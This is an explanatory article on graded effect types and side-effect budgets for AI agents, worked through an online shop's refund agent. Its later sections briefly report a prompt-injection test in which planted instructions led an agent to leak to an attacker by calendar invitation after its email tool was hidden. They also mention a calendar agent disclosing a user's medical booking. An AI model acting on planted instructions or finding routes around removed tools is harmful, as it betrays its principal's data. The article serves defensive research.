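# Graded effect types for bounding the side effects of AI agents

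## What a side-effect budget is and when it can be checked

A side-effect budget is a cap on what a program may do to the world outside it during a task, such as how many emails it may send, how much money it may pay out, or how many records it may erase. A graded effect type is an annotation in the code that states which actions the code can take and how much of each. A compiler can compare this annotation with the budget before the code runs. Programming-language researchers have worked on the underlying theory since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary software. Its use for AI agents is newer and depends on agents acting by writing programs, which some now do.

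### Agents, tools and programs

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that can act. The model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which an application's developer lists the available operations and the format of their inputs. The model then outputs a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call, and the application carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and either makes another call or stops.

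Take an online shop whose agent handles complaints about late parcels. The shop is the agent's principal, meaning the party it acts for, and for one batch of complaints the shop sets a budget of (20 emails, 500 dollars, 0 permanent deletions). The agent has four tools. Taken at face value, a single call to each can use up this much:

| Tool | What it does | Emails | Dollars | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
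| `lookup_order` | reads an order from the database | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `refund` | pays a customer back | 0 | at most 50 | 0 |
| `send_email` | sends one message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `purge_record` | erases a customer's record for good | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shop needs `purge_record` for other jobs, such as handling a customer's erasure request. This job should not use it, so its limit here is zero.

Now suppose twelve complaints come in. An agent that makes one call at a time looks up the first order, waits, sends an email, waits, pays the refund, waits, and starts on the second. The alternative is to write the whole job down as a short program:

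```
for n in [1041, 1042, ..., 1052]:      # twelve late orders
    order = lookup_order(n)
    send_email(order.customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
    refund(n, order.price)
```

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) is an early comparison of models that answered in JSON, a text format for structured data, with models that answered in Python. The JSON models were prompted to call one tool at a time, while the Python models could use loops and if-statements.

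Developers mostly adopted the second style to save money and time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a service that lets Claude write Python that calls an application's tools, so checking the expenses of 20 employees takes one script instead of 20 round trips through the model. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens at the same accuracy. But on a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks, where each turn makes only a call or two, scores stayed level and costs rose by roughly 8 percent. A refund desk therefore has good reason to switch if it is clearing a backlog, but little if it takes one complaint at a time. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, on connecting agents to large numbers of tools, adds that running generated code requires precautions including sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring.

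Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested whether models can write such programs reliably by giving 14 models the same 309 questions in both styles. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON. Three older OpenAI models lost about 20 to 27 percentage points with code because they garbled the line breaks in any script longer than one line. These results are enough to take program-writing agents seriously, but the tools were stand-ins that recorded their arguments and contacted no real service. The test therefore measured mainly whether models write calls correctly, and much less how they handle what the calls return.

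The program above fixes all thirty-six calls at the start, so a check can add up their effects before the first one runs. When an agent that makes one call at a time sends its first email, its twelfth action isn't yet written down, so a check can't include it in the total. According to Patel and colleagues, JSON calling remains the dominant interface in deployed systems, so for most agents in use today, very little can be checked in advance.

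### Two meanings of "side effect"

In programming, a side effect is anything a program does beyond returning a value, such as sending an email. Side effects can be intended, and the refund agent would be useless without them.

AI safety researchers use "side effect" for something bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Its examples include a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles, and a robot vacuum cleaner that smears animal mess around a house. In both cases the machine was doing its job, perhaps optimally given the information it had, but its model of the world left out something that mattered to people. From here on, "side effect" alone has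 the programming sense, and "unwanted side effect" has the safety sense.

Side effects and unwanted changes in the world overlap but are not the same. Sending an apology that the shop asked for is a welcome side effect, while erasing the customer's record would be an unwanted one. If generous refunds teach customers to invent complaints, that is an unwanted change that no line of the program performs. An agent that acts only through its tools can do damage only through a side effect, or through returned text that a person reads and believes, so limits on side effects are worth having. But a count of emails does not measure whether the emails are wanted. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any information that the scratch is undesirable. A budget similarly contains no information about anything its author did not think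 to count.

### From types to grades

A type tells a compiler what kind of value an expression produces, such as a whole number or a date. The type checker, the part of the compiler that compares types, works on the text of a program without running it. In some languages types also cover side effects. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, illustrate this with an AI calculator on a public website: a visitor types a request, a model writes a program to answer it, and the server runs the program. The developer declares that the program must produce a whole number and have no side effects. In simplified notation, the checker accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

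```
factorial(5)                          # accepted
delete_all_files(); factorial(5)      # rejected
```

Both lines return 120, so a checker that looked only at the returned value would pass both. In Haskell, the language Zhou and colleagues use, every operation that touches files or the network has a mark on its type, and any expression containing a marked operation is marked too. The second line therefore has the wrong type. The type checker rejects it before it runs, so no files are lost, and the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. Standard Haskell has a few features that can hide the mark, so the method depends on a restricted version of the language that excludes them.

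An effect system generalises the single mark to a list of named effects. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard, 2026) traces the idea to work by David Gifford and John Lucassen in 1986 and 1988, which gave each program a type for its result and a set of labels for the effects it might have while running. Function types carried labels too, because a function's effects happen only when it is called. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programming language for agent systems, applies the same kind of labels to tools. A tool that reads source files has `![Repo.read]` at the end of its signature, so anyone who builds on the tool can see that it reads the repository, which its input (a file path) and output (some text) would not reveal.

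A set of labels records which effects a program can have, but not how much of each. A program that refunds one customer has the same label, `refund`, as a program that refunds 50 dollars to each of eleven customers, although the second pays out 550 dollars and exceeds the shop's budget. A grade replaces the label with a quantity. The twelve-order program above has the grade (12 emails, 600 dollars, 0 deletions), which the checker compares entry by entry with the budget, (20, 500, 0). The older label sets are a special case in which every entry is either zero or unlimited. The shop needs only that distinction for `purge_record`.

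*Canonical Gradings of Monads* (Breuvart, 2023) describes counting effects as an old idea that dates back to the first effect systems. A stock example in *On Graded Monads, Distributive Laws and Costrong Functors* (2025) is a grade that records how many times a program uses a memory reference. In the general theory presented in *Unifying graded and parameterised monads* (Orchard, Wadler and Eades, 2020), grades only have to be ordered, so that one can be smaller than another, and to combine when one piece of code follows another.

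The 600 dollars in that grade is an upper bound, not a prediction. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2025), written with time, memory and blockchain fees in mind, distinguishes the budget, the bound that the checker computes from the program text, and the actual cost when the program runs. The refund program has a budget of 500 dollars. The prices are in the database, so the checker has to assume the most that `refund` can pay, and twelve refunds of 50 dollars give a bound of 600. If each order cost 30 dollars, the actual cost would be 360, within the budget, but the checker would still reject the program. This is called over-approximation, meaning that the bound may exceed the actual cost but must never be lower. A check is sound if every program it accepts stays within the stated bound when run, given the assumptions behind the check.

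Soundness requires care even in small languages. Mannucci and Thuro state a soundness theorem for programs without recursion (functions that call themselves), but their printed rules don't record a function's side effects in its type. When a program passes a function as an argument and calls it twice, the rules count its side effects only once, so the actual total can exceed the bound. The known remedy is to label function types, as Gifford and Lucassen do.

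### Three places where a limit can act

The first place to check a budget is before execution, with a type check like the ones above. This requires the full text of the program and, for each tool, a correct upper limit on what one call can do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and Xu, 2026) builds such a check on the language Scala 3 and reports that agents wrote code that passed it with no significant loss in task performance. Like the work of Zhou and colleagues, it restricts kinds of behaviour, such as leaking private data or accessing files, rather than amounts. Unlike permission to read a folder, an amount such as 500 dollars gets used up, so an agent that works through several programs in a row has to fit each new one into what the earlier ones left.

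During execution, a runtime meter can enforce the budget. This counter sits outside the model, adds the size of each action to a running total, and blocks any action that would exceed the budget. It needs the exact size of the next action, and every action must pass through it. It does not need the program's text, so it works just as well for agents that make one call at a time. It can also be used with agents that write programs. In Anthropic's service, for example, the running code pauses at every call until the application answers.

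The meter and the type check fail in opposite ways on the refund program. When orders are 30 dollars each, the meter correctly allows all twelve refunds, but the type check refuses the program. When orders are 50 dollars each, the type check refuses the program before it runs. The meter allows ten refunds and blocks the eleventh just after that customer has received an email promising money, so the shop stays within its budget but has a new complaint to handle.

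The last place to limit side effects is in training, before the agent is given any task. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world or its future options. It requires a measure of change and a weight that sets how much change counts against success at the task. It doesn't use program text or a list of tools. An agent trained this way tends to cause fewer side effects, but the penalty sets no hard limit on them.

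Designers can combine these. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose giving each task a grant of permitted effects, possibly with limits such as spending at most 50 dollars. Before execution, their model checks that the kinds of effect in the agent's plan fall within the grant, but it does not add up the amounts. It leaves those to a ledger that reserves money as the calls go out. Graded types are an attempt to check both the kinds of effect and the amounts before execution.

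How far that can go depends first on which limits a grade can express. The shop's three numbers fit easily because they are counts and sums. But "ask a supervisor before any refund above 30 dollars" is about the order of events, and "refund only parcels that really were late" is about whether a claim is true. Even some limits that do fit depend on facts that aren't in the program's text. If the program lists twelve order numbers, the checker can multiply by twelve, but the number of orders in "every late order this week" is unknown until the database query runs.

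An accepted program can still pay ten refunds to the wrong ten customers and stay within 500 dollars. It can also exceed the budget if the assumptions behind the check are false. Wei and Xiong name two assumptions for their soundness result. The declared effects of each call must cover everything the call can cause, and every effect must pass through a point of enforcement. They concede that they cannot guarantee the first for services that other companies run. For example, if the payment provider behind `refund` emails the customer a receipt, the table above is wrong, and a program with twelve messages in its text sends twenty-four.

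## Choosing what to count and how totals combine

The shop's budget counts emails, dollars and deletions, but it could count other things. A message to a mailing list is one email with perhaps 4,000 recipients, so it fits within a limit of 20 emails but far exceeds a limit of 20 recipients. Wei and Xiong describe an effect as a record of an action, the resource it acts on and, optionally, the recipients and a magnitude, any of which the shop could limit. Whatever the shop counts, a checker needs a rule for combining the grades of pieces of code into a grade for the whole program, and a way to compare that grade with the budget.

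### The algebra of grades

Mathematicians call a structure with both a preordered monoid, and Katsumata (2014), in *Parametric Effect Monads and Semantics of Effect Systems*, postulates that effects in general form one. It is a set of grades together with:

- a zero grade, 0, for code that has no side effects;
- an operation, m·n, for code of grade m followed by code of grade n;
- an order, m ≤ n, meaning that m allows no more than n.

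The dot is a placeholder. For dollars it means addition, and for other grades it means something else.

Grades obey a few laws. Because 0·m = m = m·0, adding a step that does nothing doesn't change the grade. Because (m·n)·k = m·(n·k), a programmer can move some of the steps into a helper function without changing the total. The order is reflexive and transitive, so every grade is within itself, and if one grade is within a second and the second is within a third, the first is within the third. If m ≤ m′ and n ≤ n′, then m·n ≤ m′·n′, so no program's grade can go down when the shop raises the declared maximum for one tool.

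An if-statement runs only one of its branches, so its grade is the join of the branches' grades. The join of two grades, m ∨ n, is the smallest grade at least as large as both. If one branch refunds 50 dollars and the other refunds 20, the join is 50. Katsumata's definition does not require joins, but he calls them desirable for this purpose.

Many effect systems use the join for sequences too. That works for sets of labels but gives wrong answers for amounts. The join of 50 and 50 is 50, but two refunds of 50 in a row pay out 100. Katsumata gives the example of code that prints "a" and then "b". Its output is "ab", which is not in the union of {a} and {b}.

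### Attaching grades to computations

A monad, in programming, is a type for computations that may have side effects, along with operations for building larger computations from smaller ones. A graded monad has one such type for each grade. Write `T[m] A` for the computations that produce a value of type A and whose side effects stay within m. The operations then have these types:

```
return : A → T[0] A
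bind   : T[m] A → (A → T[n] B) → T[m·n] B
```

`return` only produces a value, so its grade is zero. `bind` runs a computation, passes the result to a function that chooses the next computation, and then runs that one. Its grade combines the grades of the two computations.

For one late order, `lookup_order` has grade (0, 0, 0) and returns an order. Binding it to the step that emails the customer gives (1, 0, 0), and binding that to the refund step gives (1, 50, 0). Processing twelve such orders in a row gives (12, 600, 0).

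An ordered version also lets the checker replace a grade with a larger one. *Monadic and Comonadic Aspects of Dependency Analysis* (Choudhury, 2022) writes this as a separate rule that turns a `T[m] A` into a `T[n] A` whenever m ≤ n. The rule lets the twelve-order program also have grade (20, 600, 0), but never (20, 500, 0).

Running a computation and then returning its result unchanged should be the same as just running it. Mycroft, Orchard and Petricek explain in *Effect systems revisited* that the two versions have the same type only if the monoid satisfies the law m·0 = m. Without that law, adding a redundant return could push a program over its budget.

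### What each kind of grade can express

The table applies five kinds of grade to the refund program, leaving out the database lookups.

| Grade | Zero | One step after another | Two branches | Grade of the twelve-order program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of effects | empty set | union | union | {email, refund} |
| Number of dollars | 0 | addition | larger number | 600 |
| Vector | (0, 0, 0) | addition in each entry | larger number in each entry | (12, 600, 0) |
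| Worst severity | level 0 | higher level | higher level | level 2 |
| Set of sequences | only the empty sequence | every first sequence followed by every second | union | one sequence: email, refund, twelve times over |

**Sets** are good for ruling out effects. In a small example from Breuvart, programs can read or overwrite one stored value, and grades are subsets of {get, put}. A program whose grade lacks "put" leaves the stored value unchanged. The shop wants the same guarantee for `purge_record`, and the grade {email, refund} provides it because it doesn't include `purge_record`. Sets don't record amounts, because {email, refund} ∪ {email, refund} is still {email, refund}.

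Sets can also give a lower bound. If the checker keeps union for sequences but takes the intersection at branches, the result contains only effects that happen on every path. Mycroft and colleagues point out that this is the same algebra with the order reversed. A shop could use the lower bound to require that every run send the customer an email, which an upper bound cannot do.

**Numbers** under addition track the total amount but not who received it. A grade of 600 dollars is the same whether twelve customers get 50 dollars each or one customer gets all 600. The grade also doesn't show the order of the payments, since 50 + 20 = 20 + 50.

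Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, distinguishes systems where order matters from traditional ones, which use a single join for both sequences and branches. A footnote mentions another possibility, in which the order of steps doesn't matter but sequencing still differs from the join. Gordon knew of no published system of that kind but called it potentially useful. A spending limit works this way, since it adds amounts in sequence and takes the maximum across branches. Mycroft and colleagues describe a similar bound on how many possible results a nondeterministic program can return, which multiplies in sequence and takes the larger value of two branches.

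**Vectors** track several numbers at once. Two vectors may be incomparable. For example, (5, 600, 0) is neither within (20, 500, 0) nor above it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for capping the tokens, tool calls, computing time and money that an agent uses, divides each amount consumed by its limit and summarises the results by the largest ratio. For the refund program's bound, the ratios are 12/20 = 0.6 for emails and 600/500 = 1.2 for dollars, so the bound exceeds the dollar limit. The ratio for deletions is 0/0, which is undefined, so a limit of zero needs a separate comparison.

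Joins of vectors also lose information. Suppose that for each order the program either pays a refund or sends an apology. The branches have grades (0, 50, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and their join is (1, 50, 0), which no run reaches. This doesn't matter for the shop's limits, because they apply to each entry separately. It would matter if the shop had a limit of twelve customer contacts in total, counting refunds and emails together. A checker that tracked the number of refunds and the number of emails separately would allow for up to twelve of each and report 24 contacts, although every run makes twelve. Adding a separate "contact" entry, with a value of one for either tool, fixes this.

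**Severity** counts only the worst single action. Say the shop assigns level 0 to reading, 1 to sending a message, 2 to paying money and 3 to erasing data. A limit of level 2 is easy to explain to a manager, and it bans `purge_record`. Like sets, severity ignores how often an action is repeated, so a thousand refunds are still level 2. A worse problem is that harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. Looking up one customer's address is level 0 and emailing another customer is level 1, so the maximum is level 1 even if the email contains the first customer's address, which is a privacy breach.

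**Sequences** keep the order of events. A set of permitted sequences can express "approval before refund", and Tan and colleagues build ordered summaries of this sort into ETAS. Mycroft and colleagues give the example of a program that plays "Happy Birthday". A set-based grade lists the seven notes in the tune, while a sequence-based grade also shows that every phrase opens with two Gs. But their notation abbreviates a loop to "zero or more times", so the grade does not record that there are four phrases.

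A full list of sequences would keep that number, and a checker could compute all the other grades in the table from it, provided each event carried its amount. But the list can get very long. If the program decides for each of twelve orders whether to follow the email with a refund, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences, while the vector still has three entries. For a shop that only wants to cap totals, the vector is the better choice.

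### From sets of labels to graded monads

According to Katsumata, the main purpose of Gifford and Lucassen's first effect systems was safe scheduling in parallel computing. They were not designed to stop programs from doing harm. A compiler can check which regions of memory two expressions read and write to determine whether running them at the same time is safe. Sets are enough for this because the number of times an expression writes to a region doesn't matter.

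Monads came from a separate line of work that Eugenio Moggi began in 1989. Haskell adopted them and marks operations on files and the network with a single monad, `IO`. Philip Wadler remarked in 1992 that monads and effect systems had similar uses. Wadler and Thiemann (2003), in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, made the connection exact by labelling the monad's type with the set of effects. A function from A to B with effects σ became a pure function from A to computations labelled σ that return a B.

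The translation also simplified the rules. In the older systems, the effect of a function call was the union of three sets, from evaluating the function, evaluating its argument and running its body. In the translated version, `return` has the empty set and `bind` has the union of two sets. A call combines three sets because it contains two binds.

Wadler and Thiemann proved their system sound for sets of effects on memory, but left open what the labelled types mean mathematically and whether anything other than sets would work. Katsumata answered both questions in January 2014 by replacing set union with the operation of any preordered monoid and giving each grade its own type of computations. In the same month, *The semantic marriage of monads and effects* (Orchard, Petricek and Mycroft, 2014) proposed a similar structure and called it an indexed monad. The name "graded monad" came later.

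Katsumata gives a soundness condition that applies to any preordered monoid. So if the shop later decides to count recipients instead of emails, it has to supply correct figures for each tool, but it doesn't need a new theory.

### Grading the inputs

The grades so far describe what a program does, while a coeffect grades how it uses what it receives. In the refund loop, each pass uses the value `order` twice, once for the customer's address and once for the price, so `order` has a coeffect of 2 regardless of how many emails go out.

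Coeffects need two operations, addition and multiplication, where effects needed one. If a function uses its input in two places, the uses add. If it passes the input twice to a helper that uses it three times per call, the uses multiply to six. Grades with compatible addition and multiplication form a semiring. Liepelt and colleagues illustrate multiplication with a function that applies another function to an input, then applies it again to the result. If the inner function uses its argument r times, the original input is used r × r times.

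Quantitative type theory, the basis of the programming language Idris 2, has only three such grades: 0 for no use, 1 for exactly one use and ω for anything else. In this system 1 + 1 = ω, so `order` would have grade ω. Granule, a research language, allows finer grades. *Multi-graded Featherweight Java* (2023) lists exact counts, intervals and security levels among Granule's grades. The paper also adds grades to a small version of Java and lets programmers define their own.

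Security levels could catch the address leak that the severity grade missed. In the version that Liepelt and colleagues describe, inputs are high or low security. A function can take a high-security input and return a low-security value, but it cannot use the input. If addresses are high security and email text is low security, a program that copies an address into the text of an email has no valid type.

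### Privacy budgets

Most numerical budgets in computing limit resources the computer uses, such as time and memory. Differential privacy sets a budget for a consequence to people, namely how much statistics published from a database can reveal about any individual. It adds random noise to each answer, and a number, ε, measures how much the answer can still reveal. If two databases differ in one person's record, any particular result is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. For ε = 0.1, that is at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

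*Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard result that if step i of a program has a privacy loss of εᵢ, the whole program's privacy loss is at most the sum of the εᵢ. An analyst with a total privacy budget of 0.5 can therefore ask five questions with a privacy loss of 0.1 each.

*Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) describes Fuzz, a programming language whose types track sensitivity, the most that a function can magnify a difference in its input. Counting the patients over 40 in a hospital database has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most 1. The noise needed for a given level of privacy is proportional to the sensitivity. A program that counts and then adds noise has a type that certifies it as differentially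 private, and a program that runs two such counts needs a type that permits two uses of the database. The grade is attached to the input, so Fuzz treats privacy as a coeffect.

Reed and Pierce show how this works against someone who tries to cheat by asking how many patients are over 40 *and* named John Doe. That question also has sensitivity 1, so it gets the same noise as the general count. With an error of, say, 100 either way, the difference between 0 and 1 is too small to detect. The questioner might try to scale the answer up by asking for 1,000 if John Doe is over 40 and 0 if not, but that raises the sensitivity to 1,000, so the program needs 1,000 times as much noise.

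*Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) applies a similar idea to numerical accuracy. A function can require an approximation of 2ˣ with a relative rounding error of at most 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a programmer supplies an approximation whose type guarantees only an error of at most 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 500 times larger, the type checker rejects the call.

These precedents are encouraging for the refund agent, but both depend on a precise definition of the quantity and a proof of how it combines. Dollars meet these requirements, since two payments of $50 add up to $100. The annoyance caused by emails probably doesn't, because the tenth email a customer receives in a day is more annoying than the first. A grade can still count emails, but the count is a proxy for the annoyance the shop cares about.

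The other qualification is that, according to Haselwarter and colleagues, the most widely used deployments of differential privacy track the budget while the program runs, in trusted libraries such as OpenDP. This runtime meter, called a privacy filter, can be more exact than a type check, and it lets analysts choose their next question after seeing the last answer. Type systems check programs with little manual effort, but most don't handle data that changes as the program runs, and their complexity makes them hard to add to mainstream languages. *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (Toro, Darais and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the original Fuzz covered only the basic ε form of privacy.

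### Credits, parallel work and unknown amounts

Suppose a customer pays back a refund that the shop sent by mistake. If grades can't be negative, the total can never fall, so the repayment doesn't restore any of the shop's budget. Negative grades would let the repayment reduce the total, but a program could then exceed the limit partway through and still end within it. With a limit of 500 dollars, for example, a program that pays out 600 and then collects 100 ends at the limit after exceeding it by 100.

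A grade can handle this by recording a pair, the peak p and the net total n. One step after another then combines as

(p, n)·(p′, n′) = (max(p, n + p′), n + n′)

Paying 500 dollars, collecting 100 and paying another 100 gives a peak of 500 and a net of 500. Paying 600 and then collecting 100 gives the same net but a peak of 600. So the algebra can represent credits, but order then matters. It also can't guarantee that a credit will arrive, and emails have no equivalent of a refund. To subtract 100 dollars safely, the checker needs a guarantee that *at least* 100 will come back, and the shop's tool table contains only upper limits.

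Some privacy credits are safe to count, but justifying them takes more work. One well-known procedure takes a series of questions, reports for each whether the noisy answer exceeds a threshold, and stops at the first yes. Simple addition would count a privacy loss for every question, although the total loss for the whole series is a single ε. Haselwarter and colleagues include a rule for recovering privacy credits in analyses that go beyond addition. Their system is a logic in which people write proofs for a computer to check, so using it takes much more work than using a type checker.

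Parallel work is another gap. A monoid has one operation, used here for steps in sequence, and `bind` is sequential too. Mycroft and colleagues argue that graded monads alone are insufficient for parallelism, and they add a separate operation for it. Two jobs spend the same total whether they run in sequence or in parallel, but their peak spending can differ. If each job pays out 300 dollars and recovers all of it, the peak is 300 dollars in sequence and as much as 600 in parallel. When grades track sequences of events, the parallel grade has to include every possible interleaving of the two jobs.

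The hardest case is an effect whose size depends on the state of the world. The type of `bind` lets the second computation use the result of the first, but its grade is the same for every possible result. When the program calls `refund(n, order.price)`, the price comes from the database, so the grade has to cover the largest price the tool will accept. Repeated actions can also make the grade larger than the actual effect. Haselwarter and colleagues give the example of a program that stores its noisy answers, so that a question uses ε of the privacy budget the first time and none after that. Wei and Xiong's model keeps idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a request it has already carried out. The service then pays a retried refund only once, but a checker adding up the calls in the program text counts it twice.

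Gordon describes effect systems that track state by recording conditions before and after each step, such as which locks a program holds. A similar system could record that the refund for order 1041 is unpaid before the call and paid after it. This works for facts that only the program changes, but other users can also change a shop's database. A cap inside the tool is a simpler remedy. `refund` has a finite grade only because it pays no more than 50 dollars; without that cap, the only sound entry for dollars would be infinity.

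## Declaring what each tool can do

A type checker can analyze the refund program but not what happens inside `refund` or `send_email`, so for each tool it relies on an effect signature, the grade declared for one call. If a signature is too low, the checker's total is also too low, and the mistake can't be found from the program's text.

### When a signature is sound

Wei and Xiong call a signature an effect contract and give the condition it must meet. For a call c, meaning a tool together with its arguments, write κ(c) for the effects that the contract lists and Effects(c) for the effects that occur. The contract is sound if

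Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)

The left side includes effects on third parties, such as data that the service forwards to another company. A sound contract is therefore an over-approximation. Sound contracts protect the principal by keeping every effect within the granted authority. Any effect that occurs is in the contract of the call that caused it, and a call runs only if its whole contract is within that authority.

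For amounts, soundness requires an inequality instead of a subset relation. If a call has actual grade g and declared grade m, the signature is sound when g ≤ m in every entry. Combining grades preserves their order, so a program whose calls all meet this condition can't exceed the total that the checker computes.

The condition covers only what the budget counts. A lookup tool that also uploads every query to an analytics company still has a sound signature of (0, 0, 0) for emails, dollars and deletions. A shop that objects to the upload has to add an entry for it to the budget.

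A permission such as "may send mail" names an operation but doesn't limit who receives the mail, what it contains or what else happens, so it isn't an effect signature. Wei and Xiong describe how a policy of sending one summary to Alice loses its restrictions when it is turned into a credential for sending mail, because the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid. Their contracts depend on the call's arguments, so the contract for mailing Bob lists a disclosure to Bob, which a grant for Alice doesn't cover. If a service can't certify that much detail, its contract has to cover every recipient, and the check refuses even the email to Alice. The check also refuses any call that has no contract.

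Removing a permission may not prevent the effect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that hid dangerous tools, including `send_email`, from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. Attackers had planted instructions in the data the agent read. By the benchmark's own measure, the defence cut successful attacks from 40 percent to zero. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent still reached the attacker's address by adding it as a participant in a calendar event. A signature that counted invitations as messages would have exposed this route.

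### Signatures that developers write

The developer of a tool is usually best placed to write its signature. In Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, every tool in a simulated office and online shop declares three things:

- an effect class: pure, read, write or destructive;
- whether it is idempotent, meaning that a second identical call leaves the same state as the first;
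- a footprint, which lists the resources it reads and writes.

The tool `update_event` has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, and the analyser fills in the identifier from the call. If the identifier isn't known yet, the footprint widens to every event. Actions are classed by their consequences, so refunds and sending an email are both destructive. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

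Real tools declare much less. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on MCP's official blog, describes four optional hints about whether a tool is read-only, destructive, idempotent, or in contact with the world outside its own system. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume that it can make changes, including destructive ones, and reach outside its own system. Clients must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Each hint is a yes or a no, so none can express a spending limit of 50 dollars.

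Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry. About 74 percent of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher accounted for 45 percent of the tools and set all four hints on each. The destructive hint doesn't apply to read-only tools, and only 12.9 percent of tools had a destructive hint that applied. In a random sample of 2,766 tools, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8 percent. Of the servers in that sample with any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none, which suggests that developers decide whether to add hints for a whole server rather than for each tool.

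Written descriptions can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They count a side effect as undeclared when the code has an effect that the description doesn't disclose, which violates Wei and Xiong's condition. One example is a weather tool that also saves the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.2 percent. For about a quarter of these, roughly 470 tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. The cause may often be an outdated description rather than an attack.

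A language model made these comparisons by answering two opposite questions about each tool, whether the description matched the code and whether it didn't. A further query settled any disagreement. The researchers checked 200 of the tools that had passed and found that five were inconsistent. This method is good for finding bad signatures, but it can't prove that the rest are sound.

### Signatures from code and sandboxes

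Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University use static analysis instead in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026). Static analysis examines a tool's code without running it and considers every path the code could take. Their analysis starts from a list of library functions known to have effects such as writing files or opening network connections, then traces which of them the tool can reach. In one test, the description of a tool called `write_file` mentioned only writing a file, but the researchers had added a hidden step that reported the file's size over the network. The analysis found both effects.

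Static analysis handles limits that depend on arguments less well. The tool receives the file path with each call, so the analysis has to assume the tool could write to any file on the machine. Under a rule of "write only in the workspace folder", the analysis would reject every use of the tool. The Brown system therefore has developers wrap each file write in a small sandbox, code that intercepts the write and compares the path with limits sent by the client. A second pass of the analysis confirms that every effect goes through a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the limits.

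The researchers replayed three recorded coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The demonstration covers three chosen cases, and the system received a correct policy for each. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, whose strict types make the analysis easier than it would be for Python. The analysis also stops at shell commands, databases and web services, where it has to assume the worst possible effects.

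`refund` has the same problem as `write_file`, because its amount is an argument. The shop can enforce the 50-dollar cap in a wrapper around the tool, which then serves the same purpose as the sandbox. The payment company's own code is harder to check. The Brown method can work without showing the client any code, but the company would have to run the analysis and use special hardware to prove that its server runs the analysed program. If it won't, the shop can sandbox only its own side. The wrapper can block a 60-dollar refund request, but it can't stop the company from emailing the customer a receipt, so the shop has to rely on the company's word for that entry.

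### Capability labels in the protocol

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with compulsory labels. Every server would have to state what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. In the paper's example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because the user has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. With labels, a rule could stop data marked "private" from reaching any tool marked "external write". Data marked "unsure" could trigger a question to the user.

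Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. This is evidence for the rules but not for the labels, which the researchers assumed were correct. They would trust labels on in-house tools and suggest trusted vendors or certification for other tools.

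Capability labels work like set-based grades, so they can rule out a tool but can't express the refund agent's $50 limit. MCP may gain richer annotations, since Hungerford and colleagues count five independent proposals for new ones.

### Ranking actions by severity

The shop's severity levels ran from reading data to erasing it. Owiredu-Ashley provides a more detailed scale, for actions that serve an attacker:

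| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing harmful |
| 1 | a control blocked a harmful attempt |
| 2 | a reversible change that affects only the user |
| 3 | an irreversible change that affects only the user |
| 4 | an effect on another party or on shared data |
| 5 | new access or privileges for someone |
| 6 | a chain of harmful actions of rising severity |

Three questions, asked in order, separate levels 2 to 5: did the action expand anyone's privileges, did it reach beyond the user, and was it irreversible? Because the question about reach comes before the one about reversibility, inviting an outsider to an event (level 4) ranks above permanently deleting the user's own file (level 3).

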